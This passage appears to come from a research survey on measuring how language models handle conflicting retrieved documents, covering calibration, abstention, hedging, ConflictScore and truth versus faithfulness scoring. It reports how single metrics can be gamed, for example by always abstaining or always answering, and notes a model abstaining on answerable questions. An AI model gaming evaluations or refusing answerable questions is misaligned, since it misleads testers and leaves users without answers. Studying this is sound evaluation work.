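Most of the protocol also applies to conflicting documents, with conditions in place of steps. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap for each group because ECE tends to be too high in small groups. When they simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor, the error at its worst step was typically 2.2 times its pooled error. The Qwen agent's ratio was 2.3, so the evidence of a problem came from its signed gaps and not from that ratio.

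A baseline that used only the step number had a calibration error of 0.046, well below the agent's, although it was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures (AUROC 0.56 against 0.59). For conflicting documents, a similar baseline would use only the number of pages and their lengths. A model whose confidence is no better than this baseline's is probably making little use of what the pages say. The baseline must not use information that a live system lacks, such as which page is true.

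Lin and colleagues estimate margins of error by resampling whole runs, since all the statements in a run share one outcome. Similarly, the 920 pairs of pages in HealthContradict share only 81 questions. Treating the pairs as independent would make the results look more precise than they are, so a tester should resample whole questions.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | How a poor model can still do well |
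|---|---|---|
| Does confidence match accuracy? | Signed gap and ECE in each condition | Giving every answer in a condition the same confidence |
| Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? | AUROC | Being far too confident throughout |
| Are the answers it chooses to give right? | Selective accuracy at fixed coverage | Answering a smaller share than its rivals, if the tester lets coverage vary |
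| Does order change the answer? | Flip rate | Always answering "yes" |
| Does order change the confidence? | Change in the probability of one fixed answer | Always reporting 0.50 |
| Does the user learn of a conflict? | Share of conflicts disclosed | Adding a warning to every answer |
| Does it hedge needlessly? | Share of no-conflict controls with a hedge or abstention | Never hedging |

An evaluation should measure how much a model's confidence in one particular answer changes when the order of the evidence changes. If it compared only the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, Qwen3-8B's two near-certain but opposite answers to the cholesterol question would count as no change.

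Each of these measures rewards a bad policy when used alone. If a test counts only right answers, a model should always answer, because wrong guesses aren't penalized. A model should always abstain if the test counts only the conflicts it catches. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. But it also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. When error rates leave out abstentions, a model can lower them by answering only the easiest questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) leaves out abstentions but reports coverage alongside its error rates.

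Subtracting a point for each wrong answer, as Pham and Tran do, helps but does not remove the problem. If fewer than about 48% of the contexts were clean and the rest were wrong, then by their figures Qwen with the ordinary prompt would rank below a model that never answers. A tester could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the share of clean contexts.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model's memory and the context each lead to the right answer. The model should follow the context when only the context is right, keep its own answer when only memory is right, and abstain when neither is. This sorting exposes models that apply one policy to every question. A model that always follows its documents fails when only memory is right, one that always trusts memory fails when only the context is right, and one that always abstains fails in both cases.

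Needless hedging is harder to define. *Wrong with Confidence* counts hedges separately on right and wrong answers, which shows whether a hedge helps predict an error. But a hedge on a right answer is not always needless. If good evidence supports "yes" with a probability of only 0.60, a model that answers "yes" should express doubt, even if "yes" turns out to be true. It is fairer to count needless hedges on the no-conflict controls, if their evidence settles the question.

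### Changes in wording

A model's confidence can also change when someone rephrases the instructions. Xia and colleagues argue that calibration is therefore not enough, and they add three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across rewordings of the prompt that lead to the same answer.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across sampled answers that have the same meaning.
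- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

They used ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and sampled ten answers per question. The table shows PopQA results averaged over their 11 models. P(IK) is a small classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the model knows the answer.

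| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

P(IK) has the lowest calibration error of the four methods and a good AUROC, but it gives every answer to a question the same confidence because its input doesn't include the answer. Verbal confidence was nearly as insensitive to the answer. AUROC was only weakly correlated with sensitivity (a Kendall's tau of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the standard measures would not have revealed this insensitivity.

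These measures need some care when documents conflict. Sensitivity counts a difference in confidence in either direction, so a method that gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones could score well. If two pages are evenly matched, "yes" and "no" should both get a confidence of 0.50, and the ideal sensitivity is 0. Robustness leaves out any rewording that changes the answer, so a tester should also report a flip rate for rewordings. That rate is also a baseline for order effects. If rephrasing the instructions changes as many answers as reordering the pages, the model is unstable in general and doesn't have a specific problem with order. None of the three measures needs an answer key, so they can be used on questions with no settled answer.

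### Scoring a response claim by claim

A long response can handle one conflict well and miss another. *ConflictScore* deals with this by having a language model split the response into separate claims and compare each claim with each document. The document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the result:

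CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better on both measures. The first cholesterol page supports the claim "Exercise lowers cholesterol" and the second contradicts it, so the claim is in conflict and has a ratio of 1/2. Both pages support the claim "Exercise can raise HDL, but it may not lower cholesterol directly", because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. Both scores are therefore 0. This rule rewards a response for covering both sides. Older measures, such as FActScore, would count the first claim as fully supported because one page supports it.

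The comparison step works well. On 2,293 claims with known labels, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly judged 97.7% of the other claims to be free of conflict. It did worse on contested opinions, where the second figure was 83.5%. The researchers inspected 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the source datasets.

They then had three models use conflicting documents to write short reports on 100 contested topics. The table gives CS-C for three versions of the instructions.

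| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules for hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were in conflict regardless of the instructions. The researchers tentatively conclude that prompting has little effect, but they note that the measure could be responsible. The detailed rules ask models to attribute information to its source. A sentence such as "one site reports X and another reports Y" can become two claims, each in conflict, so a report that describes both sides fairly can score poorly.

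The scores also miss some bad responses. If every document contradicts every claim, nothing supports the claims, so none is in conflict and CS-C is a perfect 0. CS-R would penalise that response, but neither score penalises a response about something the documents never mention. *ConflictScore* therefore needs to be used with a measure of correctness.

Showing a model the conflicts in its own answer made it somewhat more accurate. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary retrieval, 86.8% with a prompt about weighing evidence, and 89.0% after it saw the conflicts and answered again. The other three models scored about one point higher on the second answer than with the prompt alone. Among the questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed 2.9% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Models given only the prompt apparently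 got no second attempt, which may account for part of the gain. One of the right answers that Gemini changed was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first said, correctly, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it.

### Truth or agreement with the documents

Pham and Tran recount that in May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. This answer would count as correct if correctness meant agreement with the documents.

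Testers can check whether an answer agrees with the context without knowing whether it is true, and this standard also suits private documents such as a shop's returns policy. *FaithfulRAG* (2025), a method for handling conflicts between the context and the model's memory, aims for faithfulness to the context, although it also has the model reject contexts that introduce logical inconsistencies. The argument for measuring truth instead is that people act on the answers.

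Scoring answers for truth can reverse the ranking produced by scoring them for agreement with the supplied page. When Han and colleagues gave models only the incorrect page, every false answer agreed with it and every true answer contradicted it.

| Model | Answers that are true | Answers that agree with the page |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 42.8% | 57.2% |
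| Qwen3-4B | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 65.8% |

The best model by one standard is the worst by the other. Switching standards makes right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so average AUROC goes from 0.477 to 0.523 even though the models' answers stay the same. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average ECE would also drop, from 0.456 to about 0.31.

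When the context contains both pages, an answer's agreement with the context is no longer informative. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition that counted a claim as faithful if at least one passage entailed it. Under that rule, "yes" and "no" are both faithful answers to the cholesterol question, and every model would score 100%. If all the passages had to support the claim, both answers would fail, and only a response that described the disagreement could pass.

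*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a looser definition, counting an answer as faithful if it did not contradict its context. Answers written without documents scored 0.978, higher than answers written with them (0.893 to 0.902), because they had no context to contradict.

A tester can score both whether the pages support an answer and whether it is true, as the LiveRAG organisers did, and tell the model which one each question is about. Half of the prompts would ask what the pages support and half would ask what is true, and the model would give a separate confidence for each. When the model reads only the incorrect cholesterol page, the right answers are "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong. For questions with no settled answer, only the prompts about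 what the pages support have an answer key, which describes what each side claims.
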